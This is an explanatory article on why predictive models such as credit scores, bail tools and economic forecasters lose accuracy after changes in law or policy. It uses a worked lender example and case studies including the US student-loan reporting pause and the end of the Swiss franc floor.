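# Why predictive models miss changes in law and institutions, and how to deploy them anyway

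## What predictors learn and what a rule change does to them

Lenders, hospitals, insurers and public agencies use predictive models to estimate things they cannot yet observe, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a patient will return within a month. A *predictor* is any model fitted to past data that maps inputs to a forecast, so it applies past patterns to future cases. It may be a scorecard that adds up a few points per applicant or a language model that processes free text.

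Some of those regularities depend on rules. A *rule change* is a new or repealed law, regulation, official policy or institutional procedure that affects the inputs or the outcome. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) studies 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018 and lists regulatory intervention among the forces that change such data over time, along with economic cycles, demographic change and the effects of the models' own decisions. A predictor can pass every test its owner runs and still fail on the first day of a new rule, because of what training does and the assumption behind the tests.

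### Training and the guarantee behind it

Training starts from a collection of past cases. Each has inputs, X, such as the entries in a credit file, and an outcome, Y, such as repayment or default. A loss function puts a price on each kind of mistake. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm: a false alarm costs 2,000 Danish kroner for the fire brigade's trip, while a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000. For a candidate prediction rule h and n past cases, the average loss is

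L̂(h) = (1/n) × [ℓ(h(X₁), Y₁) + … + ℓ(h(Xₙ), Yₙ)],

where ℓ is the loss function. The training algorithm searches a set of candidate rules for one with a low average.

The goal is a rule h with a low L(h), the expected loss on new cases. Computing L(h) requires knowing the distribution the cases come from, so the average loss on past cases serves as a substitute. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) presents this approach under its usual name, empirical risk minimisation. The past average tends to understate L(h) because the algorithm picked the rule for its fit to those cases. Practitioners therefore set some cases aside and measure the finished rule on them.

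Statistics can say how far off that measurement is likely to be. For M candidate rules compared on n held-out cases, with losses between 0 and 1, Seldin gives the bound

P(some rule has L(h) ≥ L̂(h) + ε) ≤ M × e^(−2nε²).

If an analyst tests one rule on 10,000 held-out cases, the chance that its true error rate is at least 2 percentage points above the measured rate is at most e^(−8), or about one in 3,000. If the analyst compares 1,000 rules on the same cases, the upper bound on the chance that at least one of them is that far off rises to about one in three, so careful teams keep a fresh test set for the end.

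This guarantee is strong and needs no theory of how borrowers behave. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) points out that a test set sampled independently from the target distribution is enough to validate any prediction rule, however it was derived. But nothing can guarantee that the test set comes from the target distribution. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that the held-out cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, and that conventional theory assumes the deployment distribution is the same too. A bank that tests on last year's loans therefore measures last year's error, and testing on ten times as many of those loans would only make that measurement more precise.

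Poudel (2026), an independent researcher, proves this point in the preprint *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*. He constructs two worlds that produce identical training data but have different futures. Because the data can't reveal which world they came from, every learning method has some minimum extra error, whatever the sample size. He also tested his measure of the extra error on 25 years of share indices that alternate between calm and crisis. When he computed it afterwards, using the actual share of crisis periods, it tracked the real losses in performance fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.729). It was unreliable when computed beforehand, because it required a forecast of the crises. A lender has the same problem with legislation, since its records for this year are identical whether parliament passes a debt law next January or votes it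 down.

### A lender with one input

A hypothetical lender with invented figures illustrates the mechanism. Each month 10,000 people apply for loans. Of these, 1,000 have a missed-payment flag in their credit file, and 30% of them default. The other 9,000 have no flag, and 2% of them default. The predictor learned both rates from years in which the lender lent to everyone, and it outputs 30% for applicants with a flag and 2% for those without. The lender now lends only to applicants without a flag.

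The lender earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $6,000 on a default. At a default rate of 2%, it earns an average of 0.98 × 300 − 0.02 × 6,000 = $174 per loan. It breaks even when the default rate p satisfies 300 × (1 − p) = 6,000 × p, which gives p = 4.76%. The default rate could therefore more than double before the lender lost money.

### Input shift and relationship shift

Probability theory splits the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes into two factors:

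P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X).

P(X) describes how often each kind of input occurs. For the lender, 10% are flagged and 90% are unflagged. P(Y|X) describes how likely each outcome is for a given input. For the lender, the default rate is 30% for flagged inputs and 2% for unflagged ones. Training estimates P(Y|X), and a change in the world can alter either distribution.

An *input shift*, which the technical literature calls covariate shift, changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). Suppose a recession doubles the number of flagged applicants to 2,000 while both default rates stay the same. The lender makes 8,000 loans, of which 160 default, and still earns an average of $174 per loan. It makes fewer loans than before, but the predictor is just as accurate for each kind of applicant.

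Some input shifts are more severe. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, describe a system that has learned to recognise cars from photographs taken on sunny days and is then given photographs taken in rain and snow. What counts as a car has not changed, but the training data included no such pictures. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual definitions of these shifts fail in such cases. If the training data contain no cases of a given kind, they do not determine P(Y|X) for that kind, so whether the relationship has changed there has no well-defined answer. Their own measure avoids this problem by pairing new inputs mostly with nearby old ones, which is reasonable when nearby ones exist. But after a *qualitative shock*, an event that differs in kind and not only in size from anything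 in the training data, there may be no old inputs near enough to be informative.

A *relationship shift*, or concept shift, changes P(Y|X), so the same input now leads to a different outcome. Suppose a new collection law limits what lenders may do to recover unpaid debts, and some borrowers who would have paid under pressure stop paying. The 9,000 unflagged people who apply each month have the same inputs as before, and the predictor still outputs 2%, but they now default at 6%. The lender gets 540 defaults instead of the 180 it expected, and its average loan goes from a gain of $174 to a loss of $78.

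*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls a change in P(Y|X), the relationship between inputs and outcomes, perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, since that relationship is what a supervised model is trained to estimate. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), such shifts are prevalent in tables of records, the sort of data that lenders and agencies hold, because important variables are missing, whereas image recognition suffers mainly from input shifts because people label the same picture the same way everywhere.

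The law is one of those missing variables. While the old collection law was in force, it applied to every row of the lender's data, so no column recorded it and no algorithm could have learned its effect. The 2% was always the default rate of unflagged people under that law. In a similar case from Barboza and colleagues, demand for a product depends only on its price until a new tax policy makes it depend on the tax as well.

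It is useful to separate the two kinds of shift because they need different repairs. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses the split to choose between giving existing cases new weights, finding a missing variable, and collecting new data from the place where the predictor will run. New weights can correct for a changed mix of applicants, but they cannot help the lender after the collection law, because no old case shows an unflagged borrower under the new law.

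Real changes seldom fit just one definition. A single law can alter both who applies and how they behave, so Rahman and Tabassum make no assumption about which kind of shift is at work. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes changes that come from outside a model from those caused by its deployment. Either can alter P(X) or P(Y|X), so the type of shift doesn't identify its cause. Seldin gives the example of a network congestion forecast that becomes wrong because engineers use it to reroute traffic. A rule change normally comes from outside, but a lender that tightens its criteria in response adds a change of its own.

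### When the law changes the record

Some laws change what records contain without changing people's behaviour. In *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) describe this problem in the records of a regional healthcare provider in the United States. Only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 had a vaccination tag in their electronic record, while public data put the share of vaccinated adults in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a stadium without the provider being told. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump without any change in the patients' health.

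A reporting law has the reverse effect on the lender. Suppose it requires credit bureaus to delete the missed-payment flag from 800 of the 1,000 flagged files, chosen without regard to who will repay. Those 800 people now look like unflagged applicants, so the lender accepts them and makes 9,800 loans. The predictor expects 2% of these, or 196, to default. But the 800 still default at 30%, which adds 240 defaults to the usual 180, for a total of 420, or 4.29% of loans. The average loan earns $30.

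| | Loans per month | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Default rate | Result per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either law | 9,000 | 180 | 180 | 2.00% | $174 gain |
| Reporting law | 9,800 | 196 | 420 | 4.29% | $30 gain |
| Collection law | 9,000 | 180 | 540 | 6.00% | $78 loss |

The lender stays in profit under the reporting law, though only just. Each of the 800 new loans loses $1,590 on average, and had the law deleted all 1,000 flags the whole business would have slipped into a small loss. The first visible sign is a fall in the flagged share of applicants from 10% to 2%, which a manager could easily take for good news about the applicants. (Payment pauses raised the same difficulty for real credit scores.)

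This case fits neither definition neatly. The applicants are the same people with the same prospects, but both factors have changed in the recorded data. Fewer flags appear, and applicants without a flag now default at a rate of 4.29%. Zhou and colleagues prove more generally that such a change counts as an input shift if the record shows which entries are missing and the gaps do not depend on anything unrecorded. If the missing entries are not marked, the change is neither an input shift nor a label shift, in which outcomes become more or less common while P(X|Y) stays the same. They also show that the best linear predictor for the old records can do arbitrarily worse on the new ones than a constant guess at the average outcome. A lender that refits its model after the reporting law will learn the correct 4.29% for unflagged applicants, but it cannot recover the distinction that is no longer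 in the files.

Old records can also carry traces of earlier rule changes. *From Administrative Chaos to Analytical Cohorts* (2025) examined a university's student records in which the type of school a student had attended was often blank. A simple model could predict almost perfectly which entries were blank from when and where the student had enrolled, because administrative practice had changed and the university had never collected the information for one group of students. Filling the gaps with standard methods would have introduced a false pattern.

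A change in rules or practice can alter the definition of the outcome a model predicts as well as its inputs. *Exploratory Visual Analysis for Increasing Data Readiness in Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024) gives the example of a disease that doctors diagnose differently after new findings. In lending, a law that moved the definition of default from 90 days late to 180 would cut recorded defaults at once, even if no borrower paid sooner. *Big Data is not the New Oil* (2021) warns that the effects of such changes can be hard to identify unless someone has documented the old and new definitions, because the changes may affect only some of the people in a database.

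### Predicting and intervening

Prediction and causation are easy to confuse, and Seldin separates them with the example that boxers seldom wear glasses. Someone who learns that a stranger boxes can reliably predict that the stranger sees reasonably well, but it does not follow that boxing lessons improve eyesight. The prediction rests on an association among people who chose to box for their own reasons, and that association would no longer hold if people with poor sight were sent to the gym.

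The missed-payment flag works the same way. Unflagged applicants default far less often than flagged ones, so the flag is an excellent predictor. A legislator who read that association as an effect might expect the 800 people with cleared files to default at 2%, or 16 defaults. Instead, 240 of them default, because deleting the flags did not change their finances. (In reality, a clean file might help some people get cheaper credit and so repay more easily; the invented case leaves that out.) In *Toward Structured Financial Foundation Models*, a research agenda from JPMorgan's AI group, Raman, Mishra and colleagues (2026) make the general point that, in finance, a record of what followed a given state does not establish what would follow a different action.

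The lender's records all come from months under the same collection law, so they don't contain even a misleading association between the law and loan outcomes. Formal causal reasoning can sometimes estimate the effect of changing the law, but only with evidence or assumptions from outside those records.

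## Past rule changes and what they did to predictors in use

The reporting law that cost the invented lender most of its profit has a close counterpart in the United States. In March 2020 the federal government began keeping late student-loan payments off credit files, and in early 2025 it let them back on. Economists at several Federal Reserve banks followed borrowers' files through both changes, so this case is better documented than the older cases in courts, hospitals and currency markets.

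### Credit scores and the student-loan pause

A credit score is a predictor that turns a person's borrowing record into one number, with higher numbers for safer borrowers. The credit bureau Equifax sells the Equifax Risk Score, which estimates how likely a borrower is to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within the next two years (Kowalik, Liu and Wang, 2021, *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*). The formula is secret, but such scores generally depend on payment behaviour, balances, the length of the credit history, and the number and type of loans. Most large US lenders use a rival score from the company FICO. Payment history counts for 35% of that score and amounts owed for nearly 30%, according to FICO's *Student loan borrowers at risk of delinquency when payments resume*.

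Federal Reserve economists usually call a credit score below 620 subprime, 620 to 719 near prime, and 720 or above prime. Nearly all their figures come from the same 5% sample of anonymised Equifax files, so two of their studies can agree and still share any fault in the sample.

The government changed what went into those files four times.

| When | What the government did | What the credit files then held |
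|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Paused payments on federal student loans, cut their interest to zero and marked late loans as up to date | No late payments on these loans, though old defaults remained |
| Late 2022 | Marked defaulted loans as up to date, under a programme called Fresh Start | No defaults on these loans either |
| October 2023 to October 2024 | Required payments again but kept missed ones off the files (the "on-ramp") | No late payments, whether or not the borrower paid |
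| From early 2025 | Reported loans at least 90 days late | Late payments again |

The pause covered about 38 million people, who together owed $1.5 trillion, according to the Boston Fed's *How the Student Loan Payment Pause Affected Borrowers’ Credit Access* (2025).

Scores rose most for borrowers who had been behind or in default on their student loans. *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), published on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, tracked these changes. Among borrowers who had been behind on a loan in 2019, the median score rose from 501 to 575 within a year. Borrowers already in default gained more slowly until Fresh Start, when their median rose from 564 to 608. By the end of 2024, the two groups' scores were 103 and 72 points higher than at the end of 2019. Scores changed little for borrowers who had been up to date throughout 2019. The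 Boston Fed economists write that removing the old marks raised scores "almost mechanically".

Some of the wider rise in scores was real, however. Kowalik and colleagues studied households from March to September 2020. US unemployment reached 14.8% in that period, yet the average household score rose seven points from about 712. They traced 30% to 45% of the increase to people using less of their credit-card limits, at a time when government cheques were arriving and there was little to spend money on. Mortgage forbearance, which let borrowers skip payments without a penalty on their files, protected the households that used it, but too few did to move the average. The study excluded student loans. In October 2021, Kowalik and colleagues advised lenders to watch households in forbearance more carefully, because their scores might not reflect their creditworthiness.

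Card issuers raised limits as scores rose. The Boston Fed compared people aged 25 to 40 with and without federal student loans. Between the end of 2019 and early 2024, the average card limit rose from $12,000 to $14,000 for those with loans and from $13,400 to $13,600 for those without. The increase was largest for people whose only serious negative mark had been a student-loan default. By mid-2023, borrowers with good scores and an erased default had gained about $2,300 more in card limits than borrowers with good scores and no default to erase. Those with an erased default also carried higher balances, so they used at least part of the new credit.

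### How much accuracy the scores lost

None of this shows that the scores became worse predictors. A direct test would compare the default rate a score implied with the rate that followed, separately for people with and without erased marks. *The Effects of Credit Score Migration* (Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues, 2024), by economists at the Federal Reserve Board, contains the closest calculation to such a test. In the third quarter of 2023, 15.2% of subprime borrowers' car-loan debt was at least 30 days late, up from about 12% at the end of 2019. When the economists recalculated the 2023 figure using each borrower's score from late 2019, it fell to 10.4%.

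| Car loans, third quarter of 2023 | Share of balances | Late by 30 days or more | Late subprime debt as a share of all car-loan balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime by actual scores | 16.9% | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| Subprime by scores of late 2019 | 24.0% | 10.4% | 2.5% |

The last column multiplies the two before it. The subprime band held about the same amount of late debt under both sets of scores, out of 3.5% for all borrowers. The newer scores concentrated that debt in a smaller group, which is what a lender wants from a score. But the newer scores were only a year old when the economists applied them, which gave them an advantage over the frozen ones, which were nearly four years old. Still, the comparison gives no sign that scores had stopped ranking risky borrowers below safe ones.

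The default rate among borrowers labelled subprime had changed. A lender that used 2019 data to price subprime car loans in 2023 would have expected 12% of the money to be late, but 15% was. Statisticians call this a loss of *calibration*, which means the predicted rates no longer match the actual ones, even though the model may still rank borrowers correctly. It happened because the people who moved up out of the subprime band were better payers on average than those who stayed. Driscoll and colleagues warn against treating their frozen-score figure as the true rate, because in normal times some people would also have moved down.

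Average accuracy can also hide poor predictions for a minority of people. The St. Louis Fed's *The Role of Credit Scores* (2023) found a high rate of credit-card delinquency among people whose scores had recently improved. It took this as suggestive evidence that people who improved their scores during the pandemic differed financially from those who had done so earlier. Before 2020 a rising score usually meant that someone had been paying debts on time, but in 2020 it could also mean that the government had changed an entry in their credit record.

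The reporting rule was not the only influence on late payments, and probably not the largest. Erased student-loan marks can't explain late payments by people who never had a student loan. *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates* (Adams, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) points to the growth of card debt, looser lending standards and, for car loans, higher prices and interest rates. Car prices and interest rates together raised monthly car payments by nearly 30% between 2020 and 2023. FICO's data fit that account. In the year to April 2023, new cards, car loans and personal loans had higher rates of serious delinquency than before the pandemic, both among student-loan borrowers and in the population as a whole.

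Refitting a score on pandemic data would also have caused problems. The Federal Reserve (2021) reported that delinquency among low-score borrowers fell most on mortgages and student loans, the two kinds of debt with government-mandated forbearance. Car lenders made fewer loans to people with low scores, even though more of these borrowers were applying. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2022) estimated that this reduction in lending explains up to 30% of the fall in delinquency between December 2019 and June 2021. A predictor fitted to those 18 months would have learned from government-supported borrowers and from unusually few risky loans. Lenders then expanded again. The credit bureau TransUnion counted 58.8% more new card accounts in 2022 than in 2020, though 2020 was a low base.

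### When the marks came back

In March 2025, just before the first late payments showed up in its quarterly statistics, the New York Fed published a forecast. Credit files showed under 1% of student debt in arrears, so the economists combined the Department of Education's figures for late federal loans with late private loans from the Equifax sample. This gave a "shadow" rate of 15.6% of balances at least 30 days late, which was higher than before the pandemic, and 9.7 million borrowers behind on payments. The department's figures could also mislead, because during the on-ramp year it reset loans to up-to-date status once they were more than 90 days late. At one point this caused a fall in arrears unrelated to repayment.

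Liberty Street Economics expected the credit scores of more than nine million people to drop substantially. Its economists estimated the size of the drop from borrowers who had first fallen 90 days behind on a student loan between 2016 and 2019. Two months later, its *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025) reported what had happened to scores.

| Score before the late payment appeared | Average change, 2016–2019 | Average change, early 2025 |
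|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | −87 | −74 |
| 620 to 719 | −143 to −165 | −140 |
| 720 and above | −165 to −171 | −177 |

The estimates for each band were close because a score is a fixed formula, and the formula reacted to a late student loan much as it had before the pandemic. Over 2.2 million people lost more than 100 points, and more than a million of them lost at least 150.

The forecast's count of nine million borrowers was less accurate. About 5.6 million borrowers became newly delinquent in the first quarter of 2025. A year later, FICO counted 7.1 million with a new delinquency and an average loss of 62 points, according to Auto Remarketing's *Reviewing FICO & FSA data*. The forecast was higher partly because it counted loans from 30 days late, while loan servicers report them only from 90, so some borrowers had time to catch up. Servicers had also not finished marking defaulted loans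 by the end of March, and defaults more than seven years old no longer appear on credit files.

The change barely showed in the average score. FICO (2026) reported a national average of 714, down two points in a year, and attributed the fall mainly to the return of student-loan reporting.

### Did the lower scores mean higher risk?

Shams Blanc, who runs FICO's scores for the car industry, said in Kelley Blue Book's *End of Student Debt Relief Will Change Car Loans* that about two million people with car loans had a student-loan delinquency added to their files in early 2025, and that one in five of them lost 100 points or more. Car lenders had to decide what to make of such a drop when the customer had made every car payment on time. In Blanc's view, the scores "revealed risk that had been hidden for several years". Jonathan Smoke, chief economist of Cox Automotive, said in the same article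 that many of the people who had newly become subprime were still up to date on their car loans, and that borrowers are four times more likely to fall behind on a student loan than on a car loan.

Both companies have an interest in the answer. FICO sells the score and would rather a sudden drop look like a correction than an error. Cox owns Kelley Blue Book and serves the car trade, which sells more cars when lenders approve more people. Neither published figures that would settle the question, such as the later default rate on car loans among people whose scores fell only because of a student loan.

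The two claims are compatible because they concern different outcomes. The score estimates the chance of a serious delinquency, which has gone up for a borrower already behind on a student loan. A car lender needs to know the chance of default on the car loan, which many people pay first because they drive to work. The on-ramp probably widened the gap between these two chances. FICO observed in 2023 that borrowers short of money might skip the student loan first, since a missed payment would not reach their credit files before the end of 2024. Someone who got used to skipping payments during the on-ramp and continued for a few months too long would have received the same mark as someone who had run out of money.

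Later data partly support each side. FICO's autumn 2026 report put the overall share of car loans at least 30 days late at 2.64%, slightly lower than a year before. But serious delinquency rose only in the lowest score bands, according to Auto Remarketing's *FICO explains reasons for slight dip in average credit scores within auto*.

Borrowers who went on to default on their student loans were in much worse financial shape. *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) counted 3.6 million of them between October 2025 and March 2026. Nearly 40% of those with a car loan were behind on it, and 56% of those with a credit card were behind on that. These borrowers are the worst-off part of the group whose scores fell, so their delinquency rates don't apply to everyone who missed a few payments. The rates are still evidence against the view that the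 score drops carried no information about car loans. This matters little for the car-loan market as a whole, because borrowers who are delinquent or in default on student loans hold only 2.7% of car-loan balances.

The government partly repaired the scores. Once servicers reported late payments again, the scores had their missing input back, and lenders could look up why a particular score had fallen, as Blanc advised. A lender might have tried to repair the scores earlier by keeping copies of its 2019 files and restoring the erased marks. Those marks were informative, but borrowers and their circumstances had partly changed by 2025, so the marks would have caught only a minority of the later defaulters. About one in four had been behind or in default in 2019, nearly 30% had been paying on time, and almost half had either not borrowed yet or had no payment due.

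### Bail, hospital records and court judgments

Three older studies, with results from before 2025, cover predictors outside finance. Their models are much simpler than current ones, though a simple model can fail for the same reason as a complicated one.

Judges deciding on bail consult pretrial risk tools, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. *Danger Ahead* (Koepke and Robinson, 2018) argues that a tool fitted to records from before a bail reform will overstate the risk after it. Suppose the reform includes text messages that remind defendants of their court dates. This causes a relationship shift, in which a defendant with the same age and criminal record becomes more likely to turn up. The tool still gives the old estimate. A reform may also release people whom judges would formerly have jailed, and the old records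 don't show how such people behave when free. The paper makes a legal and statistical argument and does not measure a tool's accuracy before and after a particular reform. The natural repair is to refit the tool on cases from after the reform, which means waiting for those cases to end.

Hospital models offer a more direct test, because patients' bodies do not respond to a new computer system. In 2019, Nestor and colleagues studied models that predicted outcomes such as death in hospital from electronic records, at a hospital that had changed its records system. Models fitted to the old records lost a good deal of accuracy on the new ones. A new system may store the same blood-pressure reading under a different label, which leaves the column the model relies on empty. The researchers recovered much of the lost accuracy by grouping the raw columns by clinical quantity before fitting the models.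 Building the groups takes medical knowledge, but it can be done without waiting for new deaths to be recorded.

In work published in 2020, Medvedeva and colleagues predicted judgments of the European Court of Human Rights from the text of its cases. Accuracy was lower when they trained on earlier years and tested on later ones than when the training and test cases came from the same years. Shuffling all the cases before setting some aside for testing therefore overstates how accurate a predictor will be in use, when it is applied only to later cases. This study is weaker evidence about rule changes than the hospital one, because the law, the judges and the kinds of complaint that reach the court all change over the years, and a test by year can't separate their effects.

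### The Swiss franc

From 2011 the Swiss National Bank kept the euro from falling below a set price in francs by buying as many euros as it took. On 15 January 2015 it stopped without warning, and the franc rose sharply.

Banks and currency brokers commonly use price movements from recent months or years to estimate how much they could lose in a day. At the end of 2014, the last three years of franc prices all came from the period of the floor, when the central bank had prevented any large fall in the euro. A model based on those prices would have put the chance of such a fall close to zero, and any test on data from those years would have confirmed the estimate.

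The floor was public, so everyone who used such a model knew about it, but the model had no input for it and no example of its removal. Data from before 2011 would have helped a little because it included days when the franc moved freely, but it included no day on which a central bank abandoned a promise that many people had bet on. The new prices corrected the models as soon as they entered the calculation, but the losses had already happened.

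### COVID-19 as a qualitative shock

The pandemic led governments to order lockdowns, close borders and make emergency payments, and recent economic data contained nothing like this combination. Many banks responded with overlays, which are judgement-based adjustments to a model's output for a whole group of cases.

*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) tested how well three families of time-series foundation models (TimeGPT, Amazon's Chronos and Salesforce's Moirai) forecast economic growth in New Zealand. These models are trained on a very large collection of unrelated series, such as electricity use and retail sales, so that they can forecast a new series without further training. The paper compared them with a *persistence* forecast, which repeats the latest value, and with ARIMA, a standard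 statistical method that extrapolates a series from its own past. Each model forecast annual growth one quarter ahead, for the whole economy and for three sectors, using only the earlier values of the same series.

Every model's errors rose during the pandemic years of 2020–2022. The largest Moirai model's average error for national growth rose from 0.15 percentage points in 2017–2019 to 2.54 points, about 17 times as large. Its average error for farming and the other primary industries rose from 0.62 to 1.17 points. The researchers write of errors "doubling in some cases", which fits the primary industries but greatly understates the rise for the economy as a whole.

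Moirai nevertheless remained much more accurate than the simpler models. The persistence forecast missed national growth by an average of 6.42 points in the pandemic years. The study also reports each model's error as a fraction of a naive forecast's error over the same period, and by that measure the large Moirai model hardly changed, going from 0.34 to 0.37. A team that tracked only this relative measure would have concluded that the pandemic had not made its model worse, but a finance ministry that had planned its budget around errors of 0.15 points would have faced much larger ones.

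There are two reasons to doubt even the relative success. The test covered only twelve quarters, and neither of the two larger Moirai models beat the persistence forecast on national growth at the 5% significance level. More seriously, Jetwiriyanon and colleagues acknowledge that the models' training data may have included the same series. The published descriptions of Chronos and Moirai date from 2024, after the pandemic, so a model could have learned the shape of the collapse and recovery before being tested on them, unlike any model a bank was using in early 2020.

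In 2023 and 2024, most errors were about two-thirds below their peak but still higher than before the shock. TimeGPT's error on national growth was then 2.52 times that of the naive forecast, so repeating an old figure would have been more accurate. Its inputs now included the wild swings of 2020 and 2021, and it extrapolated from them into a period that was calm again. The researchers suggest a light recalibration on new data after such an event, but they did not test one.

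### What changed in each case

These rule changes affected the predictors in three ways. Some changed how people or institutions recorded the facts. Others were made by the same institution that produced the outcome, such as a central bank that controlled the exchange rate or a court that issued the judgments. The rest changed how people behaved.

| Case | What changed | Evidence of lost accuracy | What repaired it |
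|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scores, 2020–2025 | Mainly the recording, with some change in behaviour | Indirect: late payments among subprime borrowers no longer matched past rates | Renewed reporting |
| Hospital records | The recording | Direct test across the change of system | Grouping columns by clinical meaning |
| Swiss franc | The outcome | No past data could have contained the event | New prices, after the losses |
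| Court judgments | Partly the outcome, mixed with other changes | Direct test on later years | None shown |
| Pretrial tools | Behaviour | Argument, without a measurement | Refitting on cases from after the reform |
| New Zealand growth | Behaviour, under lockdown and other rules | Direct test, possibly flattered by training data | Partial recovery with time; recalibration untested |

Predictors are easiest to repair after a change in recording, because the facts are often still available from another source. The New York Fed's economists could estimate hidden arrears from a second source before the bank's quarterly statistics showed them, and the hospital researchers could match old columns to new ones without waiting for outcomes. When the outcome or people's behaviour changes, no second source can supply the new outcomes because they have not happened yet. The owner of the predictor must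 wait for them or rely on an assumption about what the rule will do.

The credit scores also belong in more than one row. The pause erased delinquency marks and freed an average of $280 a month for the 17 million borrowers who had been making payments, and some of them may have learned from the on-ramp to pay the student loan last. A lender that restored the erased marks would have addressed only the first of these three effects.

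These cases can't be used to estimate how often a rule change damages a predictor, because researchers wrote about them when something had visibly gone wrong or when a change was so large that they expected it to. Legislatures and agencies change rules constantly, and researchers seldom write papers about predictors that keep working afterwards. Some predictors did hold up under severe conditions. A model built on investors' holdings still worked in March 2020, and credit scores apparently kept ranking car borrowers in roughly the right order throughout the student-loan pause.

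## Working out why a predictor would miss a change

Before a rule changes, the owner of a predictor can often work out why the predictor would miss the change. There are four possible reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

An *information gap* exists when the training data show what a rule does but the predictor's inputs don't show that the rule has changed. Suppose the invented lender works in two states, one of which has had the new collection law for years. Unflagged borrowers default at 6% there and at 2% in the other state, but no column records which law applied to each loan. If half the loans are in each state, the predictor outputs 4% for unflagged borrowers in both. With that column added, it could output 6% for those in the second state on the day that state adopts the law, provided that borrowers in the two states are otherwise alike.

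An *effect gap* exists when the predictor's inputs include the change but it has no data on what such a change does. A lender that has only worked under the old collection law can add a column for which law applies, but every row will hold the same value.

People may also change their behaviour in response to a rule, so that an effect measured in the past no longer holds. Suppose a law lets borrowers who have missed three payments settle their debt for half. Few people know about it in the first months, and defaults rise from 2% to 2.5%. Then debt advisers explain the scheme online, some borrowers miss payments on purpose, and defaults reach 6%. A lender that fitted its predictor to the first months would have a column for the law and a measured effect, but would still forecast too few defaults. Economists call this general problem the Lucas critique. A related problem is that predictions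 about economic systems affect the outcomes, which is why Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these systems reflexive.

Finally, a predictor may miss a change because nobody could have foreseen it. A practical test is whether an informed person could have listed the change beforehand as a possibility, even without knowing the date. Such a person could have listed the end of the Swiss franc floor, since the floor was a public policy that the central bank could drop. The combination of measures against COVID-19 in 2020 would have been harder to list.

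| Reason for the miss | How to recognise it | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Information gap | The rule varied in the training data, but no input records it | An input for the rule |
| Effect gap | The rule had one value throughout the training data | Evidence from elsewhere, or an assumption about the mechanism |
| Behavioural response | The effect depends on how people learn to use or avoid the rule | An account of their incentives, and frequent refitting |
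| Unforeseeable change | Nobody could have listed it beforehand | Limits on losses, fast detection and a way to stop |

One law can fall into several rows. The collection law leaves a single-state lender with an effect gap, and the law's effect may also grow as borrowers learn that lenders can no longer press them. If it does, evidence from the first month after the law would close only part of the gap.

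### Why more data cannot close an effect gap

The effect gap follows from a few lines of algebra. Write r = 1 for a loan made under the old collection law and r = 0 for one made under the new law. For unflagged applicants, a simple linear predictor is

predicted default rate = a + c × r.

Every training loan has r = 1, so the model predicts a + c for each one. Fitting the data gives a + c = 2%, and every pair of values for a and c with that sum fits equally well.

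| a | c | Prediction under the old law | Prediction under the new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 6% | −4 points | 2% | 6% |
| 1% | +1 point | 2% | 1% |

These three predictors make identical forecasts for every past loan, so no test on past loans can distinguish them. Another million loans from the same period would make the estimate of a + c more precise but would not narrow the choice of c. More complicated predictors have the same problem. Any predictor is a function h(x, r) of the other inputs x and the rule r, and the training loss depends only on h(x, 1), so the algorithm can give h(x, 0) any value without making the fit worse.

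A deployed predictor will still output a number when r becomes 0, and that number depends on the algorithm's conventions. A decision tree can't split on a column with only one value, so it predicts that the change has no effect. Regression software often drops such a column, with the same result. Some methods use the smallest coefficients that fit the data. If such a method counts a as well as c, it sets both to 1%, because that minimises a² + c² among pairs that add up to 2%. The lender's predictor would then halve its forecast when the law changes, even though the new law triples defaults.

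A single change within the training window makes it possible to estimate c. But the column then holds 1 before some date and 0 after it, so c also includes the effect of everything else that changed at about that time, such as a recession. The lender has observed only one change, even with 100,000 loans on each side of the date.

Poudel proved that a model trained only on calm periods has a minimum extra error, equal to the chance of a switch to crisis multiplied by a measure of how distinguishable the two regimes are. Once the data include crises, the worst-case extra error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the effective sample size. Long-lasting regimes reduce that effective size, so ten years of daily data with one switch contain much less evidence than the same number of independent observations would.

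*WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tests the solvable case, in which some driver of the outcome has already changed during the history. Its tasks come from simulators, and a forecaster must learn the driver's effect from those past changes and apply it to the values stated for the future. Each history has two different futures, so a forecaster that ignores the driver makes the same forecast for both. Success on these tasks is evidence that a forecaster can use information about a rule that has varied before, but not that it can do so for a rule that has never changed.

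### The peso problem

Economists studying currencies found that a rare policy change can distort historical data even when it doesn't happen. Mexico had long kept the peso at a fixed rate to the dollar, yet interest rates in the two currencies differed. An investor could apparently profit by holding pesos and changing them back at the fixed rate. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Peso problem*, the possibility of a large devaluation explains the difference, and in 1976 the peso floated and fell 46%. The entry credits the first empirical work to Kenneth Rogoff in 1977 and the first treatment in academic literature to Krasker in 1980.

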